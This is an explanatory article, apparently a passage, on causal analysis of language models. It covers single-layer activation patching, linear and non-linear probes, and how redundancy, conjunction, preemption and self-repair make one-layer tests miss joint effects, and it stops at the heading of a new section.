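# Testing several layers together and using non-linear probes in the causal analysis of language models

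## What a single-layer causal test measures and what it assumes

Causal analysis of a language model looks for the internal steps that produce a given output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained neural networks into parts that people can understand. Researchers change something inside the model while it runs and see how its prediction changes. The standard experiment changes one layer at a time. Researchers often pair it with linear probes, small classifiers that test what information the model's internal state holds.

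Single-layer tests can mislead because two layers may matter only in combination. Testing several layers together is meant to catch such cases. Linear probes can also mislead, because the internal state may hold information in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Non-linear probes are meant to find that information.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at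 any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added at that token. Its value at one layer and one token is called a hidden state.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions:

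middle state = hidden state + attention(hidden state)

next hidden state = middle state + MLP(middle state)

After the top layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last token by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

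### One layer sweep, step by step

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In its task, indirect object identification (IOI), a model supplies the next word of an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

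A layer sweep on this task goes as follows.

1. Choose two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. For the corrupted prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Length and grammar stay the same.
2. Choose an output measure. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is normally positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.
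3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values. Then run it on the corrupted prompt and note the measure.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one value at one layer with the saved clean value. All later layers carry on from the altered state. This replacement is patching.
5. Note how far the measure has moved, undo the change and go to the next layer.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

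score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the score is 0.5, which means the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

Patching only detects parts of the model that handle the difference between the prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what a sweep can find. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name, which leaves the same two candidate names in the sentence, they missed most of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Almost every variant of the method found all three heads when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause.

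The result of a single-layer test also depends on the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but probability is still used. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions about what not to say, patched each layer independently on 250 prompts and recorded the change in the target word's probability. A layer can appear to have no effect in such a sweep merely because the probability was already close to 0 or 1.

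Researchers patch the hidden state at a single token, or only what one layer adds. If they replaced the hidden states of all tokens at one layer, everything above that layer would repeat the clean run exactly, and the score would be 1 whichever layer they chose.

These two kinds of patch measure different things. A hidden state includes the contributions of all the layers below it, so a high score from patching it does not show that the layer itself computed anything. For example, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) takes two conversations, one where the model has answered Yes and one where it has answered No, and patches the Yes hidden state into the No conversation at the first answer token, at one of 13 evenly spaced layers. The effect is complete at the embedding and falls at higher layers as later tokens pick up the information, so the curve shows the depth at which this happens.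 To learn what a particular layer computes, one has to patch the output of its attention or its MLP.

### Sufficient and necessary

The sweep above is an example of denoising, which patches a clean value into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the clean value was sufficient to restore it. Noising patches a corrupted value into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original value was necessary to maintain it.

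Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. The last option is the same operation as noising. Wang and colleagues rejected zeros because zero is arbitrary, later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual average, and the results were noisy. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about which name a head passes on but keeps the information that it passes on a name.

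"Sufficient" and "necessary" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron one layer up responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron restores "Prize". Denoising the head does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the word embeddings all matter. A reader who saw only the denoising results would wrongly conclude that the head does nothing.

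The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any one of several components can flip a decision even though ablating any one of them cannot. In the proof's example, the decision flips once the score moves by 1. Replacing one component's value with its value from the other prompt moves the score by 1.5, while removing that component moves it by only 0.5.

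Noising and denoising give different results because everything outside the patched component still runs on the other input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the residual stream, which carries information around any patched component. Later layers then combine the patched value with the information that bypassed it. A single-layer test therefore measures the effect of a change *given* the state of the rest of the model, and that state differs between noising and denoising. In causal statistics terms, noising estimates the natural indirect effect and denoising estimates the pure indirect effect.

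### Readable: the linear probe

A probe changes nothing in the model. It tests whether a property can be predicted from hidden states, and the linear probe does so with one weighted sum per class:

ŷ = Wh + b

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, b is a list of constants and ŷ is the resulting list of scores. The highest score gives the predicted class. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* describes a training procedure in which researchers run the model on labelled texts and save its hidden states at one layer. They then fit W and b to the labels, without changing the model's own weights, and measure accuracy on held-out texts. On the IOI task, the label might be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. With two classes, the probe amounts to a single direction in the space of hidden states and a threshold along it.

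High accuracy on held-out texts means that the property is linearly readable at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives two examples, both from models that handle images as well as text. In Chameleon-7B, probe accuracy was essentially perfect at every layer, although the layers were not causally equivalent. In one processing path of BAGEL, the probe did just as well, but removing the direction, or a larger subspace, produced no selective effect. In either model, probe accuracy would have been about the same at every layer, so the researchers could not have used it to choose where to intervene.

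### The two assumptions

Probes take less compute than patching, so researchers usually run them first. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers train probes at many places in the model, rank the places by probe accuracy, and then test the top candidates by patching or ablation. Drawing an explanation from the results requires two further assumptions. The first is additivity, which means that the effects of different layers add up, so their combined effect can be worked out from single-layer scores. The second is that the property lies along a direction in one layer's hidden state.

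Additivity seems natural in a network that works by adding vectors, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits. Vig and colleagues explicitly assumed that there were no interactions in a 2020 study of gender bias that helped bring patching to language models. Their results supported this assumption, but their prompts differed by a single pronoun, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that interactions shrink when the clean and corrupted prompts are that similar.

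The architecture does not guarantee that changing one layer's hidden state has linear effects on later ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, works through what happens when one adds a vector v to the hidden state at some layer. If the effects were linear, every later hidden state would shift by v, or by some simple function of v. But the layers above now compute on a different input, so although the stream is still a sum, the vectors they add to it change as well. This happens because their MLPs and rescaling steps are non-linear, and their attention heads may draw on other tokens.

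In practice additivity holds for some sets of components and fails badly for others. The experiments in *Accordion* (2026) removed groups of layers from a language model and compared the rise in prediction error with the sum of the rises from removing each layer alone. For two sets of six layers spaced apart, the joint effect was 0.84 and 0.93 of the sum. For sets of six or nine neighbouring layers it was only 0.16 to 0.27. (The sets contain different layers, so the spacing may not be the cause.)

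Separate ablations can also underestimate a joint effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven heads of the IOI circuit together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30 logits, while their separate effects added up to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. Wang and colleagues had already found an extreme case in GPT-2 small, which still did well on IOI when they knocked out any single MLP after the first layer but could not do the task when they knocked out all of those MLPs together. In a single-layer sweep, each of these MLPs would have seemed nearly irrelevant.

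The assumption about directions is a working version of the linear representation hypothesis, whose best-known wording, from 2022, is that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. There are good counterexamples to the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it allows any given feature to be an exception. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose limiting the claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and bias b predict it with an average error below a stated tolerance. That the model uses the representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

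That is a sensible repair, and it shows how little we can assume in advance. The theoretical results in favour of linear structure cover only the final layer, while sweeps mostly concern earlier layers. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, but Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

The counterexamples also differ in how much trouble they cause for linear probes. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle. No single direction captures a circle, but a linear probe with one weighted sum per day can still tell the seven points apart, because each day's sum can be highest at that day's point. A small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) stores token position in concentric shells. A linear probe cannot separate an inner shell from the outer one that surrounds it, because no flat boundary lies between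 them.

### Why the assumptions are independent

The two assumptions are easily confused because "non-linear" describes the failure of either. A toy model with two variables shows the difference.

Let layer 3 write a number *a* into the residual stream and layer 7 a number *b*, each 0 or 1 and each along its own direction. A fixed output step, which nobody patches, multiplies them, so the output is *ab*. On the clean prompt both numbers are 1 and the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt both are 0 and so is the output. Linear probes read *a* and *b* without error. A linear probe above layer 7 can even read the product, because *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5 only when both are 1. Nothing is wrong with the assumption about directions. Patching what the layers write gives these effects:

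| Layers patched | Gain from denoising | Loss from noising |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 7 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model produces an output only when two layers both carry the right information. A denoising sweep, which restores one layer at a time, finds no effect for either layer. A noising sweep, which corrupts one layer at a time, attributes the entire effect to each layer, for a total of 2 on an output that can only fall by 1. A more expressive probe would not help, because the linear probe already recovers all the available information. Only a test that patches both layers together gives the right total. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which the internal representations of instructions are linearly separable but their combined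 effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Now suppose layer 3 writes both numbers, *p* and *q*, each either +1 or −1, and no other layer writes anything relevant. The property of interest is whether the signs agree, and the output is *pq*, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The clean prompt has signs (+1, +1) and the corrupted prompt has signs (+1, −1). Patching layer 3 moves the output from −1 to +1, which is the full effect. Patching any other layer does nothing, so the single-layer effects add up exactly to the full effect.

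The linear probe fails, though, because no weights *u* and *v* and constant *c* make *up* + *vq* + *c* positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. The scores for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive, but the scores for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. The best linear rule gets three of the four cases right, and logistic regression, a common way to fit linear probes, ends up at chance when the four cases are equally frequent. A probe that can multiply *p* by *q* gets all four right. Patching layers in pairs would not help here.

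Something similar happened with OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a non-linear representation. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The colour of a disc depends on both whose disc it is and which player is to move, just as agreement in the toy depends on both signs. The researchers solved the problem by relabelling the property, without a non-linear probe. Other labels are worth trying before concluding that a model encodes something non-linearly.

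Sometimes several kinds of linear readout all fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests whether a task's answer can be recovered from the residual stream in 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own unembedding, applied to intermediate hidden states, recovered the answer in 61 of them, and a trained variant of that method recovered it in one more. In another five, only a probe with a non-linear hidden layer worked, and in the last five nothing did. The paper counts the five that needed the non-linear probe as non-linear encoding. That may be slightly generous, since neither of the simpler readouts was a linear probe fitted to the task itself, and such a probe might have recovered the answer in some of them.

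A mismatch in the results can suggest which extension to try. If the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect, the next step is to patch layers together. A non-linear probe is worth training when a patch at one layer changes the behaviour but a linear probe there detects nothing. Patching layers together can require many tests, since a model with 12 layers has 66 pairs of layers and one with 32 has 496, not counting groups of three. A non-linear probe is quick to run, but it may learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer.

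## Why a test of one layer can miss or misjudge a joint effect

A single-layer sweep gives misleading results when the effect of one layer depends on what another layer is doing. This has four common causes. Redundancy means that either of two layers is enough to produce the output, and conjunction means that the output needs both. In self-repair, later parts of the model compensate for a change made earlier in the same run. In preemption, an early layer performs a function that a later one would otherwise have performed, so the later one is inactive and looks unimportant.

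### Redundancy and conjunction

Suppose two layers write the numbers x1 and x2, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is max(x1, x2). If a researcher noises only layer 1, x2 is still 1, so the output stays at 1. The same happens if they noise only layer 2. Noising both layers changes the output from 1 to 0. Each separate effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the pair is superadditive, meaning that its joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

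The toy example from the previous section, with output x1 × x2, is a conjunction. The losses from noising x1 and x2 separately sum to 2, while noising them together gives a loss of 1.

Denoising reverses the picture. In the corrupted run both numbers are 0. Restoring either input to the maximum brings back the whole output, so each layer now scores 1. Restoring either input to the product brings back nothing. For values of 0 and 1 the reason is an identity:

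max(x1, x2) = 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)

If either of two layers can produce the output, the output disappears only when both are missing, so noising one layer at a time misses the redundancy. Swapping "present" and "missing" gives the conjunctive case, where the output appears only when both layers are present, and denoising one layer at a time misses it. A researcher therefore needs both sweeps to detect both arrangements.

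Values inside a real network are rarely 0 or 1, but saturation has much the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that can each bring a third close to its maximum value. When both are active, removing only one barely changes the third.

A simple relay between layers can also resemble both a conjunction and a redundant pair. Suppose layer 1 writes a value and layer 2 only copies it to where the output step needs it. Noising either layer causes a loss of 1, as in a conjunction, and denoising either restores 1, as in a redundant pair. The sweep counts the same signal twice because it passes through both layers, and no non-linear effect is involved. Such relays are to be expected because layers are stacked, so a noising sweep whose scores add up to more than the joint effect is weak evidence of a conjunction until a denoising sweep supports it.

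### Preemption and self-repair

Philosophers illustrate preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken even if she hadn't thrown, because Billy's rock was on its way. In a language model, the equivalent of Billy's rock is a component that does nothing as long as an earlier one has produced the result.

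In a toy version, let u be 1 if the prompt contains the information needed for the answer and 0 otherwise. Layer 1 writes x1 = u. Layer 2 writes 0.7 × u × (1 − x1), so it contributes only when the information is present and x1 is 0. The output is the sum of the two. On the clean prompt, layer 1 writes 1 and layer 2 writes 0. Ablating layer 1 raises layer 2 to 0.7, so the output falls by only 0.3. Ablating layer 2 alone changes nothing, and ablating both lowers the output by 1.

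Layer 2 is a backup here, and its response to the ablation is one form of self-repair. A model can also make up for a lost layer without a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a later component that cancels 70% of what an earlier one adds to a logit. If the early component adds 1, the later one adds −0.7 and the output is 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the cancellation, so the output falls by only 0.3, although the component had been adding 1.

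The table shows the effect of patching layer 1, layer 2 and both layers in each toy example. A negative number means that the output moved in the opposite direction.

| Arrangement | Loss from noising | Gain from denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: max(x1, x2) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Conjunction: x1 × x2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Relay: layer 2 copies layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Preemption: layer 2 is a 70% backup | 0.3, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
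| Cancellation: layer 2 cancels 70% of layer 1 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.7, 0.3 |

Neither sweep finds the backup layer, layer 2. It writes 0 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so swapping those values changes nothing. Its effect appears only if the researcher ablates layer 1 first. Ablating layer 2 as well then lowers the output by a further 0.7. A cancelling layer is easier to find, because ablating it raises the output.

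With a perfect backup, noising layer 1 would cause no loss either, so the losses would match those seen with redundancy. Layer 2's output would then distinguish the two cases, because it changes after the ablation if layer 2 is a backup and stays the same if the two layers are redundant. Mueller expects simple ablations to find the early cause and miss only the later one. This is right for partial backups, and the measurements of real models suggest that most backups are partial.

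### How much of a lost layer the model makes up for

Wang and colleagues saw backup heads take over from ablated ones in GPT-2 small, on a single task. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this effect in a larger model, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

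They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds straight to the logit of the most likely token. They calculated it by multiplying that output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the model's final rescaling step fixed. The total effect is how far the same logit moves when they replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and run the rest of the model. They used 15 replacement prompts because a single replacement gave noisy results.

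For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also break later layers that relied on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every other layer again. In their examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The late MLPs, which normally push the most likely token's logit down, pushed it down less after the ablation. Both changes helped make up for the ablated layer's lost contribution.

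The repair was large but incomplete. At the middle layers, where it was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, and past layer 13 the fitted repair was below 100% at every layer. If a middle attention layer had been adding 2 logits, ablating it would lower the output by roughly 0.6, so a sweep would understate the layer's direct contribution by a factor of about three. The paper also reports that at layer 23, the size of the lost contribution accounts for 92% of the variance across prompts in the later layers' response. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how much of the lost logit was restored.

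The split of the repair between attention layers and MLPs also varied with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, later attention layers did more of the repair, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that this repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. The Chinchilla-style model showed repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of prompt, ablated only whole layers, and measured repair only in the logit of one token. They could not tell whether the backup layer also replaced the information that other layers would have drawn from the ablated one, and they noted that finding out would require ablating several layers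 together.

Rushing and Nanda asked whether the effect held for single attention heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of the data it had trained on. Their definition is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

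Many heads in the later layers were partly repaired after removal, and the same held in other models of various sizes. The amount of repair differed from head to head and, within one head, from token to token. There was almost no repair for some tokens, while for others the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head *raised* the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda say their data rule out, for example, the claim that late heads are all 70% repaired, so the 70% from the Hydra study may not carry over to another model.

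Even heads in the last layer showed some repair, although no attention or MLP comes after them in this model. The cause is LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by its own size before the unembedding. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then for a head with nothing above it

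change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A small change in the stream's size can offset much of the effect of removing a head. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, with no other component involved.

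Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in a smaller Pythia model and measured the ratio on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of these tokens when the replacement was a value from other text, on 99% when it was an average value, and on all of them when it was zeros. They estimate that LayerNorm contributes around 30%, but they describe that figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair. These are different quantities, so the figure is only a rough guide.

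The rest of the repair comes from attention heads and MLPs. Within an MLP, a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, the top repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons contribute most varies with the text. For one head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so switching off a fixed list of neurons cannot prevent repair.

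Why models repair themselves is still unclear. One idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. If one head fails to reduce it, a later head that is able to can still do so. The backup heads in GPT-2 fit this hypothesis, but Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models do not seem to repair the loss of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what came after it last time. The LayerNorm effect suggests that part of self-repair is just a side effect of the arithmetic when ablation puts the model in states that did not occur in training.

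Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one usually stands out even when repair lowers its score considerably. But uneven repair can move components near the cutoff to either side of it. They recommend avoiding ablation with zeros, or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed during the ablation. This removes one source of repair, but backup components can still compensate, and components that normally cancel part of the ablated component's effect can still cancel less.

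### Neighbouring layers that counteract each other

Ablation triggers self-repair, but layers also work against each other in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major families of open models, on nearly all tokens of varied texts. The correction appears during pretraining, the first phase, when a model learns to predict text, and it is strongest on punctuation and numbers. How strongly a layer corrects depends on what the previous layer wrote. The correction covers only a small subspace of the residual stream, and the correcting layer reinforces other subspaces.

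One proposed explanation for the correction is the "propose-and-reject" hypothesis, in which a layer may write several candidate features into the residual stream and later layers then filter out the ones that do not fit. This is a conjecture about the correction's purpose, and the correction could exist even if the conjecture is wrong.

The correction affects a single-layer test much as cancellation does in the toy example. A patch measures the layer's contribution after its neighbour has corrected it, and because the correction adapts, it is likely to change with the patch. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that the correction helps explain why weak steering fails.

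In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) saw a steering vector fade in this way. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness and other qualities. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the hidden states, so they used the probe's weights as a direction and added it at one layer. The ratings did not change. Probes showed that the shift was clear at that layer but gone a few layers later, so it did not reach the output. When they added vectors at layers 7 to 14, the shift lasted to the output and the ratings moved.

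Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but it depended on the vector. They also tried the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of texts, and that vector worked at a single layer. A probe's weights are chosen for reading a property, and the best direction for reading it may not be one that later layers pass on. Adding vectors at eight layers is also a bigger intervention than adding one. Still, the experiment shows that a null result from steering one layer is not enough to conclude that the model ignores the property. In this model, the same concepts could be steered with a different vector at one layer or with the same kind of vector at several.

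A model can also recover during a response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that in 3.8% of its responses Llama-3.3-70B broke off, restarted and gave a better answer while the steering was still on.

### A sweep that found almost nothing

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) tested layers one at a time and found that hardly any had an effect. The model processed each of 300 questions about finance, medicine or transport twice, once with a right answer attached and once with a wrong one. Marín then replaced the input to one layer in the wrong-answer run with its value from the right-answer run and measured how far the right token's logit recovered, on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

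In LLaMA-2 13B, the mean recovery was −0.01 for the middle layers and −0.05 for the late ones. It was slightly higher in Mistral 7B, at 0.32 on questions where a surface cue points to the wrong answer. The standard deviations were close to 1 throughout, because large effects on individual questions went in both directions and cancelled out in the averages.

Marín considers two explanations for the result. Processing may be spread over many layers, each contributing too little to notice, or it may depend on one decisive place that the method failed to detect. Marín recommends patching spans of consecutive layers to distinguish between them.

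A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, gave the opposite result. Recovery was about 1 at every layer, including the first, and reached 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín argues that a patch at the first layer cannot restore the answer and that a valid recovery value cannot exceed 1. The software stores this model's layers under a different name, and Marín concludes that the patch inserted values from the wrong depth. Marín therefore excludes StableLM from the paper's conclusions.

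The argument about the first layer does not hold for the design the paper describes, though the patch may well have been faulty. In that design, the two runs differ only in their last token, so replacing that token's whole hidden state at any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the right-answer run. Recovery should then be exactly 1 at every layer, and the scores that need explaining are the near-zero ones from LLaMA-2 and Mistral. However, the paper's sample answers are whole sentences. If the model processed those, the runs differed at many tokens, and patching one of them could easily have little effect. Until someone settles which happened, the LLaMA-2 result is poor evidence for or against a joint effect.

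Testing several layers together does not always solve this problem. When a patch replaces the whole hidden state of the last token, also patching the layers just below it changes nothing, because the highest patch overwrites the others. Patching several layers adds information only if the patches replace what each layer adds to the hidden state, or if they cover tokens that later tokens use information from.

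### Enough to flip a decision, yet not needed for it

The previous section mentioned the proof in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that every single patch can flip a decision although no single ablation does, so that each component looks sufficient and none looks necessary. This can happen even when nothing in the model interacts or repairs itself. In the proof, several components each add a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Take two inputs, A with a positive score and B with a negative one, and write c(A) and c(B) for what one component adds on each. Then, for the run on B,

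patching the component from A moves the score by c(A) − c(B)

ablating the component moves the score by −c(B)

Patching measures how much a component differs between two inputs, while ablation by deletion measures how much it adds on the input being tested. Either measurement can be large when the other is small. For example, a component that adds the same large amount on both inputs has no patching effect, but deleting it may still change the answer.

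An example with three components, using the numbers from the previous section, shows the joint effect. Each component adds −0.5 on B and 1 on A, and a constant adds 0.5, so the score is −1 on B and 3.5 on A. Patching one component raises the score on B to 0.5, while deleting one raises it only to −0.5. Deleting two raises it to 0, which is on the boundary, and deleting all three raises it to 0.5 and flips the decision.

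Yet the effects on the *score* are additive. Each deletion moves it by 0.5, and all three together move it by 1.5. The joint effect seems to arise without individual effects only if the researcher records the decision and not the score. Even when the score is recorded, a patch gives 1.5 and a deletion gives 0.5, because the two tests measure different things.

The paper tests the idea on small transformers trained to look up values by key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the displayed key as is or decode it first. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of answers correct. The two tests differed, as the theorem allows, but less sharply than in the toy example, because the ablation also made many answers wrong.

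The same patch had a median recovery of 1.04, slightly above the supposed maximum, which is relevant to the StableLM result. Recovery can't exceed 1 when a patch replaces the model's entire state, but it can when the patch replaces one component. The paper attributes the overshoot to redundancy, but its own construction doesn't support that explanation. With three equal components, a single patch covers 1.5 of a gap of 4.5, a recovery of one third. In an additive model, recovery exceeds 1 only if something else has an opposite effect that the patch doesn't also restore. A cancelling layer of the kind McGrath and colleagues found could have that effect.

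### Causes that a search over single components leaves out

Mueller concludes more generally that researchers who ablate components one at a time and keep those with a large effect will systematically overlook redundant ones, and cannot tell from their results how many they missed. Most causal work on neural networks relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. When two causes are each sufficient, E still happens if either one is removed, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

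Testing one layer at a time keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that the effects it misses are unlikely to be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will miss the more redundantly stored kinds in particular. A component whose measured effect is reduced but not eliminated can also be missed, because researchers usually set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it.

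It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Pruning and distillation, two ways of making a network smaller, often reduce accuracy only slightly, so networks must contain a good deal of redundancy. But in 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model where components were active together and each was fully sufficient. Often several components each add a measurable amount, and then a sweep will find them. In the joint ablations described in the previous section, groups of heads or MLPs mattered much more together than separately, but this does not settle the question because backups would produce the same result.

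Mueller also argues that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while ablating A leaves the output almost unchanged. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will drop A and leave B unexplained.

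In an example Mueller gives, Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. They found a feature in layer 3 that responds to things in sequence, but found nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the target instead of the model's final output. This search found features the first had missed, starting with first-layer features for particular numbers, then features for series of numbers, then features for increasing series. It also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample, so looking for local causes can also add clutter.

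One remedy is to test in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise running noising as well as denoising. Mueller extends this advice to ablating a component where it is active and forcing it to a high value where it is not. A component counts as a cause if either test changes the behaviour. The backup layer in the preemption toy writes 0 on both prompts, so patching between them cannot reveal it, but forcing it to write 1 on the corrupted prompt would raise the output.

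Using varied texts also helps distinguish components. A component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may look interchangeable if every prompt is about countries, but they may respond differently to prompts on other subjects.

For preemption, researchers can ablate the components they have already found and search again. This doesn't work for redundant causes that are active together, because the first search finds neither. Finding them would in principle require testing every combination of components, which is impossible for all but the smallest models. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that builds a set by repeatedly adding the component that most increases the joint effect. In the max toy, even a greedy search has no basis for choosing a component at the first step if it only uses noising, because both candidates score 0.

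A test of a single layer may avoid the problem with chains if all the relevant information has to pass through that layer and the researcher replaces the layer's whole state, because no path then leads around the patch. Mueller offers this as a question for future work and does not extend it to redundancy. The reasoning seems to apply to redundant components below the layer, since replacing the whole state replaces both contributions at once, but it does not apply to backups above the layer, which can still respond to the change. Such a patch also gives up most of what the sweep was meant to find out, because it shows that the information was in the state but not which components put it there.

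## Calculating how much one component's effect depends on the others

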